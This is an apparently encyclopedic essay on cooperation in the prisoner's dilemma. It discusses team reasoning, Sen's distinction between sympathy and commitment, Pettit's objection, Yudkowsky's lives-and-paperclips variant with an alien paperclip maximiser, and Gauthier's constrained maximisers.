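In High and Low, caring about the other player's payoff, however much, gives neither player a new reason to choose High. If each player gives the other's payoff a weight of α, the values 2, 1 and 0 are all multiplied by 1 + α. With equal concern (α = 1) they become 4, 2 and 0, and a player still has reason to choose High only if she thinks the probability that the other will choose it is above 1/3. A dislike of inequality changes nothing either, because the two players always get the same amount.

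Team reasoning doesn't require the players to have the same values, so it can also apply to a real prisoner's dilemma. Theories of team reasoning differ over what a team's goal should be, but if the two selfish prisoners in Table A aimed as a team to minimize their total years, they would find mutual silence best. Each would then stay silent. This would be true cooperation if she still personally preferred to go free alone and hadn't adopted the team's ranking as her own.

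An extra goal can't fully explain team reasoning in High and Low. A sceptic may suspect that team reasoners' payoffs have changed because they also want the pair to do well. But in this game, what is good for the pair is already good for each player, so adding the pair's success to the payoffs leaves both equilibria in place.

Duijf makes a more sophisticated version of the objection, and Colman replies to it in his article. Duijf proved that some payoffs would lead individual reasoners to make the same moves as team reasoners. These payoffs represent people who care about the joint actions they take part in. If such a player chooses Low while the other chooses High, she values the outcome as if both had chosen Low. Colman asks why anyone would value outcomes this way.

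He also shows that the same proof works for any theory that predicts what the players will do, however implausible, so it can't show that team reasoning is really a matter of payoffs. The proof gives each player 1 if everyone makes the predicted moves and 0 otherwise. In High and Low, a player with these payoffs never does worse by choosing High and sometimes does better. Also, if the original payoffs already covered everything the players cared about, there is nothing left to add to them.

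Colman's argument is stronger. Players with his artificial payoffs don't care whether they match on Low or fail to match, so if one of them learned that her partner had already chosen Low, she would have no reason to do the same. Anyone who preferred 1 to nothing would switch to Low. Still, Duijf's proof shows that we can't tell how a player reasoned just from seeing her choose High.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

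Another approach borrows from Kant. In an ordinary equilibrium, a player asks what would happen if only she changed her move, whereas a Kantian player asks what would happen if everyone made the same change. *Universalizing and The We* describes the economist John Roemer's version, in which players choose only among situations where everyone acts alike. These players choose High, and Ruth and Daniel stay silent because 8 is more than 6. Even selfish prisoners in Table A stay silent, because each gets 3 if both are silent and 2 if both confess.

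Acting alike is sometimes a mistake, though. In another of Regan's examples, the result is worth 3 if both people push their buttons, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Two people who always make the same move can get at most 3. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggested that in such cases each person should randomise in whatever way would be best if everyone did it. Here each should push with probability 0.8, which gives an average of 3.2. As Regan notes, that is still less than 4. Team reasoning doesn't settle who should push either, because it's equally good for either person to push alone, so the players need some other way to decide.

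*Universalizing and The We* treats Kantian reasoning as a player's choice. A player who "universalizes" her move gets a psychic payoff equal to what she would have got if the other player had made the same move. In Table A, a prisoner who universalizes silence values the outcome at 3 even if the other prisoner confesses and she serves five years. The paper compares this to forgiveness. If she universalizes confession and the other prisoner stays silent, she goes free but values the outcome at only 2, which the paper compares to guilt.

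A prisoner who does not universalize would still do better to confess if she knew that her partner would stay silent, because she would get the full five years of freedom. In the one equilibrium where both prisoners behave the same way, each stays silent with probability (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/3 in Table A. Each then gets an average of two years and four months of freedom, four months more than if both always confessed.

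Universalizing, which the paper calls a "we-strategy", works by changing payoffs. A prisoner who universalizes silence gets a payoff of 3 whatever her partner does. In High and Low, a player could universalize High in the same way and be content with a psychic payoff of 2 while both players received nothing. Her choice is safe for her because she no longer needs the other player to do anything.

### A second kind of true cooperation

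Regan also uses the phrase "true co-operation", by which he means that two people are trying to bring about a result they both value by coordinating what they do. Each must understand the situation and know that the other understands it and is well-meaning. This is different from making the cooperative move while preferring (D, C). If Whiff and Poof are both selfish, and each pushes because he wrongly believes it will benefit him personally, they get the full 10 without cooperating in Regan's sense.

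False beliefs about each other can have the same effect. Suppose Poof wants the best result but believes that Whiff is selfish, and that Whiff mistakenly thinks pushing is in his own interest. Poof then pushes because he expects Whiff to push, and if Whiff works this out, he pushes too. Regan denies that they have cooperated, because Poof never saw Whiff as a partner. He requires only a few levels of correct beliefs about each other's beliefs, not an endless series, as long as nobody has a false belief at a higher level.

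Gold and Sugden (2006) likewise argue in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* that an equilibrium isn't always a cooperative action. They object that standard analyses of acting together imply that people in any equilibrium have a collective intention. The two strangers who both confess in Table A are in equilibrium, and each may correctly expect the other to confess, but few people would say they are confessing together.

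This is a second sense of true cooperation, and people can cooperate in either sense without the other. A prisoner who would prefer to go free alone, but stays silent on principle and expects nothing from her partner, cooperates only in the first sense. When Whiff and Poof push because each recognises the other as a partner, they cooperate only in the second, since neither has given anything up. Regan concedes that many people would also call it cooperation if two prisoners with different aims overcame their dilemma.

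People with identical values need the second kind whenever the better move depends on what the other person does. Their values give them a reason to look for the best joint plan, but don't guarantee that they will recognise each other as partners. It is unclear whether team reasoning can solve this problem. The philosopher Roth argues that team reasoning is fundamentally different from individual reasoning only if a team reasoner can rationally believe, without evidence, that the others are team reasoners too. If Ruth has good evidence that Daniel will stay silent, individual reasoning already favours silence, so team reasoning differs only in requiring her to rely on him without such evidence.

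Gold and Colman make the more limited claim that choosing the best outcome for everyone can be rational for a person who identifies with the group. That seems right, but Ruth can identify with a group of two while Daniel thinks only of himself. If she stays silent and he confesses, she serves five years, so she has good reason to want evidence about him. Two sisters have had years to collect such evidence, while two strangers who hold the same impartial morality may have none.

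## Telling a changed goal from a goal given up

Some prisoners stay silent because they want their partner to be free. Others might stay silent even though they still most want to go free alone. Only the second kind can be true cooperators, and several philosophers doubt that anyone can deliberately act against what they most want.

Much of the debate is about Amartya Sen's work. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished two ways of acting out of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. In the 1980s he added a more radical claim, that committed people sometimes don't act on their own goals at all.

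### Three assumptions about self-interest

Economists who describe people as self-interested often lump together three assumptions. Davis (2004), in *Identity and Commitment*, quotes Sen's definitions, which come to this:

- *Self-centred welfare*: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and other features of her own life, without sympathy or antipathy toward anyone else.
- *Self-welfare goal*: her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
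- *Self-goal choice*: she bases her choices entirely on the pursuit of her own goals, whatever they are.

A person can violate one of these and still satisfy the others. Suppose Ruth is miserable whenever Daniel is in prison, and she stays silent to spare herself that misery. Her welfare depends on what happens to him, so it isn't self-centred. But her goal is still her own welfare, and she acts on that goal. Sen uses the word *sympathy* for concern for another person that directly affects one's own welfare.

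Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, finds two kinds of sympathy in Sen's essay, one that is only a feeling and one that moves a person to act. If Ruth feels terrible about Daniel but confesses anyway, she has only the feeling. Economists can handle both kinds quite easily by adding her misery to her payoffs, and Peacock thinks this is why Sen was more interested in commitment.

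Sen says *commitment* involves "breaking the tight link" between a person's welfare and her choice. His example is helping to remove misery that doesn't make the helper suffer. Ruth would be committed if she stayed silent because she wanted Daniel to be free, even though she would never learn his fate. His freedom is now one of her goals, so she violates the self-welfare goal, but she still satisfies self-goal choice because she is pursuing something she wants.

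Sen's other examples of commitment include voting, telling the truth and working conscientiously. He notes that people also make sacrifices for their class, community or occupation, and the cause may be a bad one. A gang member who goes to prison to protect a murderer may be as committed as someone who goes to prison for a just cause.

Sen's more radical claim is that commitment can violate self-goal choice too. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he says that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others. Pettit named the two possibilities. In *goal-modifying* commitment, a person recognises what others want and how her behaviour affects them, and changes her own goals in response. In *goal-displacing* commitment, she keeps her goals but acts on another person's goals, a group's goals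 or a moral norm instead.

| | Self-centred welfare | Self-welfare goal | Self-goal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Goal-modifying commitment | May be satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| Goal-displacing commitment | May be satisfied | May be satisfied | Violated |

The middle cell of the bottom row may look odd. A woman whose only goal is her own welfare could still keep a promise that makes her worse off. She would still have that goal, but she wouldn't be acting on it.

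Philip Kitcher's definition of altruism in *The Ethical Project* (2011) fits the middle row. The philosopher compares what a person wants when her action affects someone else with what she would want if it affected only her. She is an altruist if seeing what the other person wants has brought her desires closer to that person's, and she expects no benefit in return. With nobody else involved, Ruth would want as many free years as possible. If seeing what Daniel wants makes her prefer three free years each to five for her and none for him, Kitcher would call her an altruist. But if she still wants the five years and stays silent on principle, she doesn't meet his definition, even if her silence helps Daniel.

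### Acting as if one had other preferences

Sen had an earlier proposal for how people might cooperate without wanting different things. Cudd (2014), in *Commitment as Motivation*, describes a 1974 paper in which he imagined prisoners choosing which ranking of the outcomes to act on. They could use the ranking they really have, in which going free alone comes first. They could act as if they had the preferences of an assurance game, or as if they had what Sen called other-regarding preferences and always wanted to cooperate. In Table A, the results are:

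| Ranking that both prisoners act on | What they do | Free years for each |
|---|---|---|
| Their real ranking | Both confess | 2 |
| An assurance ranking | Both stay silent if they trust each other | 3, or 2 without trust |
| An other-regarding ranking | Both stay silent | 3 |

The prisoners still prefer 3 years to 2, so if both act as if they had other-regarding preferences, both do better by their actual preferences. Sen later described people as having a *meta-ranking*, a ranking of preference rankings. A person might think it best to have an other-regarding ranking, second best to have an assurance ranking, and worst to have the one she has.

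Ruth could respond to her meta-ranking by coming to prefer mutual silence, or she could only act as if she preferred it. Cudd points out that these are different. In the first case she has modified her goal, and in the second she has displaced it. Peacock, in the *Conclusion* to his book on Sen, remarks that Sen describes violations of self-goal choice in terms strikingly similar to those for acting on an as-if ranking.

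An as-if ranking describes behaviour, though, without explaining why anyone would behave that way. Sen recognised this when he discussed Japanese employees who literally worked themselves to death. He said that as-if preferences described their choices well enough formally, but that understanding what was going on required something more.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson complained that Sen never explained why acting on commitment is rational. Cudd replies that, in a prisoner's dilemma, a person satisfies her own preferences better by acting on preferences that aren't hers than by acting directly on her own.

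This is true of the pair but not of either prisoner alone. Choosing which ranking to act on has the same structure as Table A, as choosing how much to care did, and acting on her real ranking leaves Ruth two years better off whatever Daniel does. So she can't justify acting on the as-if ranking by what she gains from it. She would need another kind of reason, and Sen suggests one when he describes cooperation as a kind of social thinking that is part of living in a community.

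### Two tests for a silent prisoner

Suppose Anna and Beth separately play the game in Table A with Daniel, and both stay silent. Anna cares about a year of his freedom as much as a year of her own. Beth cares only about her own freedom, but she and Daniel promised each other to stay silent, and she keeps her promises.

Both women say nothing, but their goals give different values to the outcomes. Anna adds up both prisoners' free years, while Beth counts only hers:

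| Outcome | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent (C, C) | 6 | 3 |
| She confesses, Daniel stays silent (D, C) | 5 | 5 |
| She stays silent, Daniel confesses (C, D) | 5 | 0 |
| Both confess (D, D) | 4 | 2 |

We can use these numbers for two tests. Both are arithmetic on Table A and not findings from an experiment.

Suppose Daniel confesses while his partner stays silent. If his partner is Anna, she would have preferred him to stay silent too, but given what he did, her silence produced a total of 5 free years instead of 4. She spends five years in prison but has lost nothing by her own values. If his partner is Beth, she has 0 free years and would have had 2 if she had confessed. She may be proud of having kept her word, but she gave up free years she wanted.

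Now suppose Daniel and his partner both stay silent, but a clerk accidentally files her statement as a confession. By the time anyone notices, she is free, Daniel is in prison, and nobody can reverse the mistake. If the partner is Anna, she is sorry, because the two of them have 5 free years in total instead of 6. If she is Beth, she prefers the result, because she has 5 free years instead of 3. Beth kept her promise and got the outcome she had wanted all along.

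The accident is a better test than betrayal, because someone who never gave up a goal can also lose by being betrayed. In the earlier assurance game, R is 4 and the prisoner's concern weight is 0.5. If she stays silent and Daniel confesses, she values the outcome at 2.5, compared with 3 if she had confessed too. She has lost something by her own values, as Beth did, but she stayed silent because she wanted to cooperate with a cooperator. The accident correctly shows that she gave up no goal, since she values mutual silence at 6 and going free alone at 5, and so would be sorry about the clerk's mistake.

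The accident test also works when a prisoner has both motives. Suppose that in Table A a prisoner has a concern weight of 0.5 and has also promised to stay silent. She values going free alone at 5 and mutual silence at 4.5, so the accident makes her better off by 0.5, compared with 2 for Beth. In general, the gain is 2 − 3α, where α is the concern weight, and it falls to zero when α is 2/3. Her concern for Daniel therefore offsets 1.5 of the 2 she would otherwise give up by staying silent, and her promise has to make up for the remaining 0.5.

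People may not answer such questions honestly, or may not know the answer. Few of us would like to admit being pleased that a clerical error sent a friend to prison.

### Pettit's objection

Pettit accepts goal-modifying commitments but doesn't think that goal-displacing ones make sense. On the usual philosophical view, to be an agent is to act in pursuit of one's goals. Beth stays silent on purpose, not by reflex or because someone has gagged her, so she must be pursuing a goal. That goal is to keep her word, and it evidently matters more to her than two years of freedom. If so, she has acted in line with her goals, which now include one she didn't have before she made the promise.

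Cudd objects that Beth could not have stayed silent *as an agent* acting on a goal that isn't hers. If something outside her own motives made her stay silent, her silence wasn't an expression of her agency, and if her own motives did, she was acting on her own goals.

Sen is aware of this problem but thinks such cases are ordinary. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines an airline passenger in a window seat whose neighbour asks her to lower the shade so that he can see his screen and play a computer game. She likes the sunshine and thinks the game is a waste of time, but she lowers the shade. It would be strange to say that his playing the game is now her goal, since she might be pleased if the shade jammed open.

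Pettit could reply that the passenger has a different goal, such as being polite. He could give the same reply to any example Sen chooses, because we can always describe what a person did on purpose and then call doing it her goal. This makes the objection very hard to answer, but it also suggests that the objection depends on what "goal" means.

Schmid (2009), in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice*, takes a goal to be whatever has to happen for someone to have done what she intended to do. If I intend to close a door and a draught closes it first, my *desire* for the door to be closed is satisfied, but my *intention* isn't, because I intended to close it myself. I can intend to get you to close the door, but I can't intend your closing it, because I can only intend what I think I can do. If goals belong to intentions in this way, I can't pursue your goal without making it mine. Schmid compares this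 to death, since I can die for you but can't die your death.

He adds in a footnote that the problem disappears if goals are simply states of affairs that people desire, since one person can easily act to bring about a state of affairs that another wants and they don't.

The clerk's mistake also shows the difference between intention and desire. Both women intended to stay silent and did, but the mistake gave Beth the state of affairs she most wanted and deprived Anna of hers. Pettit is therefore right that Beth's silence served a goal if a goal is what an intention aims at, but not if a goal is a state of affairs she wants, because confessing would have served that goal better.

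A further question is whether Beth thinks she has a reason to keep her word because she wants to keep it, or wants to keep it because she thinks she has a reason. Schmid discusses John Searle's example of a man who orders a beer in a bar. Searle says that the order itself gives the man a reason to pay, whether or not he wants to. When the man recognises this reason, he forms a "secondary" desire to pay.

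Schmid finds these secondary desires too convenient. People often know that they have a reason to do something and still don't do it, and Searle doesn't explain why recognising a reason produces a desire in some cases but not others. A more natural explanation might be that the man already wanted to be trustworthy. But Schmid is also dissatisfied with explanations that always start from a person's desires, because people sometimes feel bound by a commitment that goes against everything they want, including what they want for others. Both sides agree that the man ends up intending to pay, but they disagree about whether the desire or the recognition of a reason comes first.

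### Schmid's appeal to shared goals

Schmid defends Sen without relying on the looser meaning of "goal". He starts from Sen's remark that people who identify with a group come to partly disconnect their choices from their own goals. Ruth can see herself as one of a group with Daniel, and the goals she then acts on may be theirs as a group, rather than hers or his. She doesn't have to identify with Daniel so completely that she pursues his goals instead of her own. That would be hopeless, because she would still be Ruth, trying to be Daniel.

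Schmid gives the example of two people playing a duet. Each intends to play her part as a part of what they are doing together, not merely to play it while the other happens to play his. She has a goal of her own, but an observer can't understand it without knowing about the duet. Schmid calls such goals "we-derivative", a term borrowed from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars.

He is careful not to treat the group as an extra person. In a football match, the players' actions are all there is to see, but we can't describe what each player is trying to do without mentioning the team.

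This is a good account of duets, but it changes Sen's claim. Sen said a committed person may act on something other than her own goals. Schmid says she acts on her own goals, which depend on a shared one. Pettit could agree with most of this. He could say that Ruth adopted the goal of doing her part because she belonged to a group, and he would then call her commitment goal-modifying.

Schmid's other example is meant to show that a person can share a goal without individually aiming to contribute to it. Some passers-by are pushing a car together when one of them suddenly feels estranged from his role. He no longer aims to contribute, although he still thinks of moving the car as "our" goal. Schmid admits that such cases are rare and perhaps pathological, but he uses them to argue that people who share a goal *should* do their part. Saying that they should makes sense only if it is possible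 for them not to.

He seems right about that, but the example does little to support Sen. If the man stops pushing, he has a shared goal but isn't acting on it, and Sen needs an example of someone who acts without having the goal. If the man keeps pushing, he must still intend to push, and Pettit can ask what goal he is pushing for.

Many of Sen's examples of commitment don't involve a joint project. Someone who relieves a stranger's suffering, or tells the truth to a person she will never meet again, may have no group in mind. So shared goals explain at most some commitments.

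Shared goals make the accident test harder to interpret. Suppose Ruth and Daniel share the goal of serving as few years as possible between them, but Ruth would personally still like to go free alone. She could say the clerk's mistake was bad for the two of them, since they have 5 free years instead of 6, but good for her, since she has 5 instead of 3. She may have no single answer to whether she is sorry. Players who reason as a team could be in the same position. To apply the test to Ruth, we would need to ask which outcome she would pick if she could choose freely and had no part to play in any joint plan.

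### Hausman's wider notion of preference

Hausman agrees with Sen that people act from many motives. But he thinks economists should use one notion of preference, wide enough to include all of them, and then study what shapes people's preferences. Beth's promise matters to her, so her total ranking should reflect it.

Sen objected to this approach in *Rational Fools*, where he called the person with "one all-purpose preference ordering" a rational fool. He thought a single ranking couldn't represent a person's choices, welfare and moral views at once. But Hausman doesn't use a single ranking to represent all three, since he can describe the person's welfare separately.

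The accident test shows how this could work. Table A uses (D, C) for every case in which the prosecutor has a confession from her and none from Daniel. But Beth might go free because she betrayed Daniel, or because a clerk made a mistake. If we list these as separate outcomes, the two women rank them like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Both stay silent | No middle place, because the other two are tied | Free by betrayal; free by mistake |
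| Beth | Free by mistake | Both stay silent | Free by betrayal |

Beth's ranking is consistent, and she is doing what she prefers when she stays silent. By Hausman's standard, she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because she ranks mutual silence above going free by betrayal. But she still differs from Anna, because she cares about what she herself does, while Anna cares about how things turn out for both of them.

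This explains how Beth's promise can determine what she does without changing which distribution of prison years she would like best. It also shows a problem with defining preferences broadly. If outcomes can include how they came about, any act of principle can count as satisfying a preference. We then learn little from hearing only that Beth preferred to stay silent, and we have to say what the ranking contains before we can say whether a goal has changed.

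Hausman therefore agrees with Pettit that people do not act against their preferences, but he keeps the distinction that Sen cared about. His approach describes Beth well, as long as we don't infer from her "preferring" silence that she cares about Daniel.

### Cudd's tacit commitments

Cudd tries to find room for goal-displacing commitment by looking at behaviour that people don't think about. She distinguishes five ways in which a commitment can explain what someone does. Applied to a prisoner's silence, they are roughly:

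| Why she stays silent | Is she pursuing her own goal? |
|---|---|
| She wants a reputation for loyalty because it will benefit her later | Yes |
| She has thought about informing and adopted a principle against it | Yes |
| Her community condemns informers, and she has made its morality at least partly her own | Yes |
| She identifies with a group and acts as if she had preferences that aren't hers | No, according to Sen |
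| She follows a conventional rule against informing without deciding to | No |

Standard economic models can handle the cases in the top three rows, because the prisoner in each is maximising something she wants. Cudd's own proposal is closest to the bottom row. She thinks people have *tacit commitments*, which regulate their behaviour without their knowing it. People in Kansas wear formal suits in 100°F summer heat, and many have never asked themselves why. Someone who always cooks the food of his homeland may be following a habit that marks him as a member of a group, without intending it to.

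Cudd says that these people aren't pursuing their own goals but are still agents, because she defines agency broadly, as acting in response to norms. This includes forming and pursuing a goal, which she calls *autonomy-agency*, and acting on internalised norms without attending to them, which she calls *identity-agency*. An economist can still model a tacit commitment as if it were a goal, as long as he doesn't claim that the person really has that goal.

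Such behaviour is common, and a prisoner might well stay silent because she grew up in a place where nobody talks to the police. But Pettit could answer that goals don't have to be conscious. A driver who brakes at a red light isn't usually thinking about her safety, but safety is still her goal. Cudd accepts that some habits serve a person's own goals without her noticing. She distinguishes these habits from tacit commitments by their history, because the person acquired them to pursue conscious goals that the habits still serve.

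History may be hard to trace, but we could also try to tell the two apart by pointing out to the prisoner what she is doing. If she says she sees no reason to protect Daniel and starts talking, the norm was probably guiding her without being her goal. If she says she would never inform on anyone, the norm may have been her goal all along, or she may have adopted it as a goal only when we pointed out what she was doing. Cudd says that once a person explicitly embraces a tacit commitment, it is no longer tacit, and we can explain her actions in the ordinary way.

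This limits what tacit commitments can do for Sen. With a tacit commitment, a norm can guide people who have never made it their goal. But the prisoners Sen was interested in understand the offer. One of them might work out that confessing would be better for her and still decide to stay silent, and her commitment would not be tacit. Cudd's solution applies to people who haven't thought about what they are doing, so it doesn't cover the deliberate choices that Pettit's objection is about.

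### Which part of the dispute is verbal

Pettit and Sen could agree about everything in Beth's mind. She would most like to go free alone, but she intends to keep her word, and she stays silent because of her promise. If they still disagree about whether keeping her word is one of her "goals", they disagree only about what "goal" means.

If every intentional act serves a goal by definition, self-goal choice is true of everybody, whatever they do, so it gives an economist no grounds for predicting that Beth will confess. To make that prediction, he has to assume that she will act to get the outcome she most wants, and her case shows how that assumption could be false. Defending self-goal choice with the wide meaning of "goal" therefore doesn't justify predictions that need the narrow one.

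Whether a particular prisoner is like Anna or like Beth is a question of fact, and the answer affects what she will do if the situation changes. Here are three changes, again worked out as arithmetic from the women's goals and Beth's promise:

| What changes | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel says she is free to confess, but he will stay silent | Stays silent (6 against 5) | Confesses (5 against 3) |
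| She can give up one year of her freedom to give Daniel two | Accepts (a total gain of 1) | Refuses (a loss of 1) |
| Two silent prisoners get 2.4 free years each instead of 3, and Daniel will stay silent | Confesses (5 against 4.8) | Stays silent, at a cost of 2.6 years |

In the bottom row, Anna confesses even though she cares about Daniel, because she cares about the total, which with these sentences is slightly higher if she goes free and he serves five years. She would make the same choice if she were the one who had to go to prison. Beth doesn't care about Daniel or the total, but she has promised not to confess, so Daniel is safer with her. If he released them both from any obligation, he would be safer with Anna under the original sentences.

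People can also disagree about whether Beth is rational. Someone who thinks a rational person always brings about the outcome she most wants, when she can, will say that Beth has made a mistake. Sen thinks that recognising other people's goals can itself be part of rational thought, so a person may have good reason to follow a rule her own goals don't favour. Calling promise-keeping one of Beth's goals doesn't settle whether it was sensible of her to give up two years of freedom for it, and neither does Pettit's account of what it is to have a goal.

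## Testing cooperation between players who share no values

Beth stayed silent because she had promised to, but we could be sure of her reason only because we stipulated that she cared nothing for Daniel. Real people usually care at least a little about each other. A real prisoner who stays silent and says it was on principle may also have acted partly out of concern for her partner, and it is hard to tell how much.

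To find out whether there are other reasons to cooperate, we need two players whose goals would conflict under any plausible amount of concern for each other. Each must prefer (D, C) to (C, C) even after counting everything they care about, including what happens to the other player.

### Lives and paperclips

In his 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that the usual prisoner's dilemma story can't provide players who share no values, because it asks readers to pretend that they are selfish. He compares this to telling a jury to forget how events turned out. People may well prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and mutual defection to cooperating while their partner defects. But he says they don't really prefer defecting against a cooperating partner to mutual cooperation, because the thought of that partner spending years in prison moves them.

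He therefore changes the players. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and only a certain substance can cure it. They can produce the substance only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, an agent that cares about nothing except the number of paperclips in its own universe and can make paperclips from the same substance. The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will again. Just before they lose contact, each has one chance to seize more of the substance for itself, although seizing it destroys some. Seizing is defection:

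| | The maximiser plays C | The maximiser plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity plays C** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity plays D** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the other side does, humanity saves another billion people by seizing the substance, and the maximiser gets one more paperclip by doing the same. But if both defect, each gets half of what it would get if both cooperated.

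Concern for the other player can't plausibly make humanity prefer to cooperate. By cooperating, humanity loses a billion lives and gives the maximiser two more paperclips, so people would have to value one paperclip more than 500 million lives. Yudkowsky also stipulates that the maximiser feels no pleasure, pain or sense of betrayal, so there is nothing to sympathise with. He chose the numbers to make readers indignant at trading lives for paperclips. Defecting seems right here, even though many people feel that confessing in the prison story would be mean.

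Yudkowsky's claim about what people prefer in the usual story is too strong, though. In Table A, a prisoner can care half as much about her partner as about herself and still prefer to go free alone, so the prison story can be a real dilemma for her even though she isn't selfish.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that the payoffs are supposed to cover everything a player cares about, including the other player's outcome. He said that nearly all textbooks and lecturers get this right, but students mostly still misunderstand it. Yudkowsky answered that his complaint was that teachers say the payoffs include everything, then illustrate them with money or prison sentences, which don't. Hanson agreed that the new example makes the point clearer, but he would still begin an introductory course with the prisoner example because beginners need something simple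 and vivid.

Hanson and Yudkowsky hardly disagree about game theory. Both think the payoffs should be utilities, and their exchange doesn't depend on whether utilities describe states of mind or, on the revealed-preference reading, choices. But Yudkowsky's paperclip example gives readers a prisoner's dilemma to think through, which Hanson's definition of the game can't do. A reader who is proud of cooperating in the prison story may only be proud of caring about her partner, and she can find out by asking herself what she would do in the paperclip example.

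Hanson's rule also applies to Yudkowsky's table, which lists lives and paperclips. Yudkowsky asks us to compare the outcomes while leaving aside the actions that produced them. If someone thought seizing the substance was so dishonourable that she would rather lose a billion lives, her utility payoffs would put (C, C) first, and she wouldn't be in a dilemma. Few people would go that far, so the table presents a dilemma for nearly everyone.

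### Raising the stakes between friends

We can also build a dilemma without an alien. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay kept the players caring about each other and changed the material payoffs. Suppose Ruth and Daniel are playing for thousands of dollars, and each counts the other's money half as much as their own. That gives two-thirds of the weight to their own payoff and one-third to the other's. If one defects alone, the defector gains 10 and the cooperator loses 5. Their utility payoffs are:

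- For the defector, 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (−5) = 5.
- For the cooperator, 2/3 × (−5) + 1/3 × 10 = 0.

When both players make the same move, they receive equal sums, so weighting changes nothing and the payoffs stay at 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. (The commenter used 1 for mutual defection, which makes no difference here.) The four payoffs are the same as in Table A, but they include the players' concern for each other. Ruth has already counted Daniel's loss and still prefers to defect. Adding half of the other player's payoff to a player's own instead gives 7.5, 4.5, 3 and 0, which are in the same order.

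The more the players care, the further apart the defector's and cooperator's material payoffs must be to produce utilities of 5 and 0:

| Concern weight | Defector's material payoff | Cooperator's material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 1/2 | 10 | −5 |
| 0.8 | 25 | −20 |
| 1 | None will do | None will do |

The defector's payoff in this table is 5/(1 − α), which grows without limit as the concern weight α approaches 1. At a weight of 1, each player cares equally about both players' payoffs. Both then assign the same value to any given outcome, so no material payoffs could make an outcome worth 5 to one player and 0 to the other.

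Raising the stakes in this sense means widening the gap between the defector's payoff and the cooperator's. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand isn't enough, because Ruth's gain from defecting and Daniel's loss grow by the same factor, so the concern weight she needs stays at 2/3. With payoffs of 10, 3, 2 and −5, it rises to 7/8.

People who are fond of each other can therefore face a real prisoner's dilemma if one of them can gain enough at the other's expense. This version doesn't require guessing how a paperclip maximiser thinks. But friends have many other reasons to treat each other well, such as gratitude and old promises, so it is harder to tell which reason they are acting on. Yudkowsky's version removes most of those reasons.

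### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Yudkowsky doesn't say in the essay what humanity should do. When a reader thought he was recommending defection, he replied that he hadn't said he would defect. If humanity has a reason to cooperate, it can't be concern for the maximiser.

David Gauthier offered such a reason in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains his argument, which concerns players whose goodwill and shared goals are absent or too weak to change how they rank the outcomes. Gauthier distinguishes two kinds of people:

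- A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever she expects to be best by her own lights.
- A *constrained maximiser* does her part in a mutually beneficial plan if she expects to do better that way, given how likely the others are to do theirs, than she would if nobody cooperated.

A constrained maximiser compares cooperating with mutual defection, and ignores what she could get by exploiting a cooperator. Let q be the probability that Daniel stays silent in Table A. Silence is worth 3q to Ruth, and mutual confession is worth 2. If she is a constrained maximiser, she therefore stays silent when q is above 2/3, whereas a straightforward maximiser confesses whatever q is.

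Gauthier argues that agents do better by being constrained. Suppose that each side can see what kind of agent the other is, and that the paperclip maximiser has a probability p of being constrained. If humanity is straightforward, the maximiser won't cooperate with it, so both defect and 1 billion people live. If humanity is constrained, 2 billion people live when the maximiser is also constrained and 1 billion when it isn't, for an average of (1 + p) billion. Humanity therefore does better by being constrained if p is above zero, and equally well either way if p is zero.

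Visible concern didn't help the two selfish prisoners in Table A, because it couldn't change what the other prisoner did. But a constrained maximiser's move depends on what the other player is like. Humanity's character therefore gives a constrained paperclip maximiser a reason to cooperate, even though neither cares about the other.

But the argument covers only two dispositions and assumes that people can see each other's, though Gauthier has a more complicated version in which they can only partly see them. Two constrained maximisers might also fail to cooperate with each other. If each cooperates only when she expects the other to, each may wait for the other, as in an assurance game. We could redefine constrained maximisers as people who cooperate with other constrained maximisers, but Mintoff objects that this definition is circular.

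Richmond Campbell suggested looking for some other property, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second. A constrained maximiser would have this property herself and cooperate with exactly those who also have it. This avoids circularity because we can tell whether someone returns cooperation without first knowing whether she is a constrained maximiser. In Yudkowsky's case, though, humanity would have to learn whether an alien it has never dealt with would return cooperation.

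Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, rejects Gauthier's argument, saying it relies on the benefits of meeting again, which prisoners who choose only once don't have. That seems to be a misreading. In Gauthier's argument, a player benefits because the other player sees their disposition before a single game, so the argument depends on what the players can see of each other.

### A disposition worth having and an act worth doing

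Even if Gauthier is right that it pays to be a constrained maximiser, it may be irrational to act like one. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit accepts that a person can have good reason to acquire a disposition, but denies that this makes acting on it rational.

In his main example, a man and a woman live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is like. The man keeps threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both, to make the woman his slave. She protects herself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

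Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one had good reason to acquire it. A woman who had good reason to learn to ignore threats should therefore keep her coconut when threatened, even if she dies for it. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but later added that she must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. Parfit replies with a version of the story in which she would have died some time ago if she hadn't learned to ignore threats. The disposition has then been good for her on the whole, so by Gauthier's new principle she should still die over a coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

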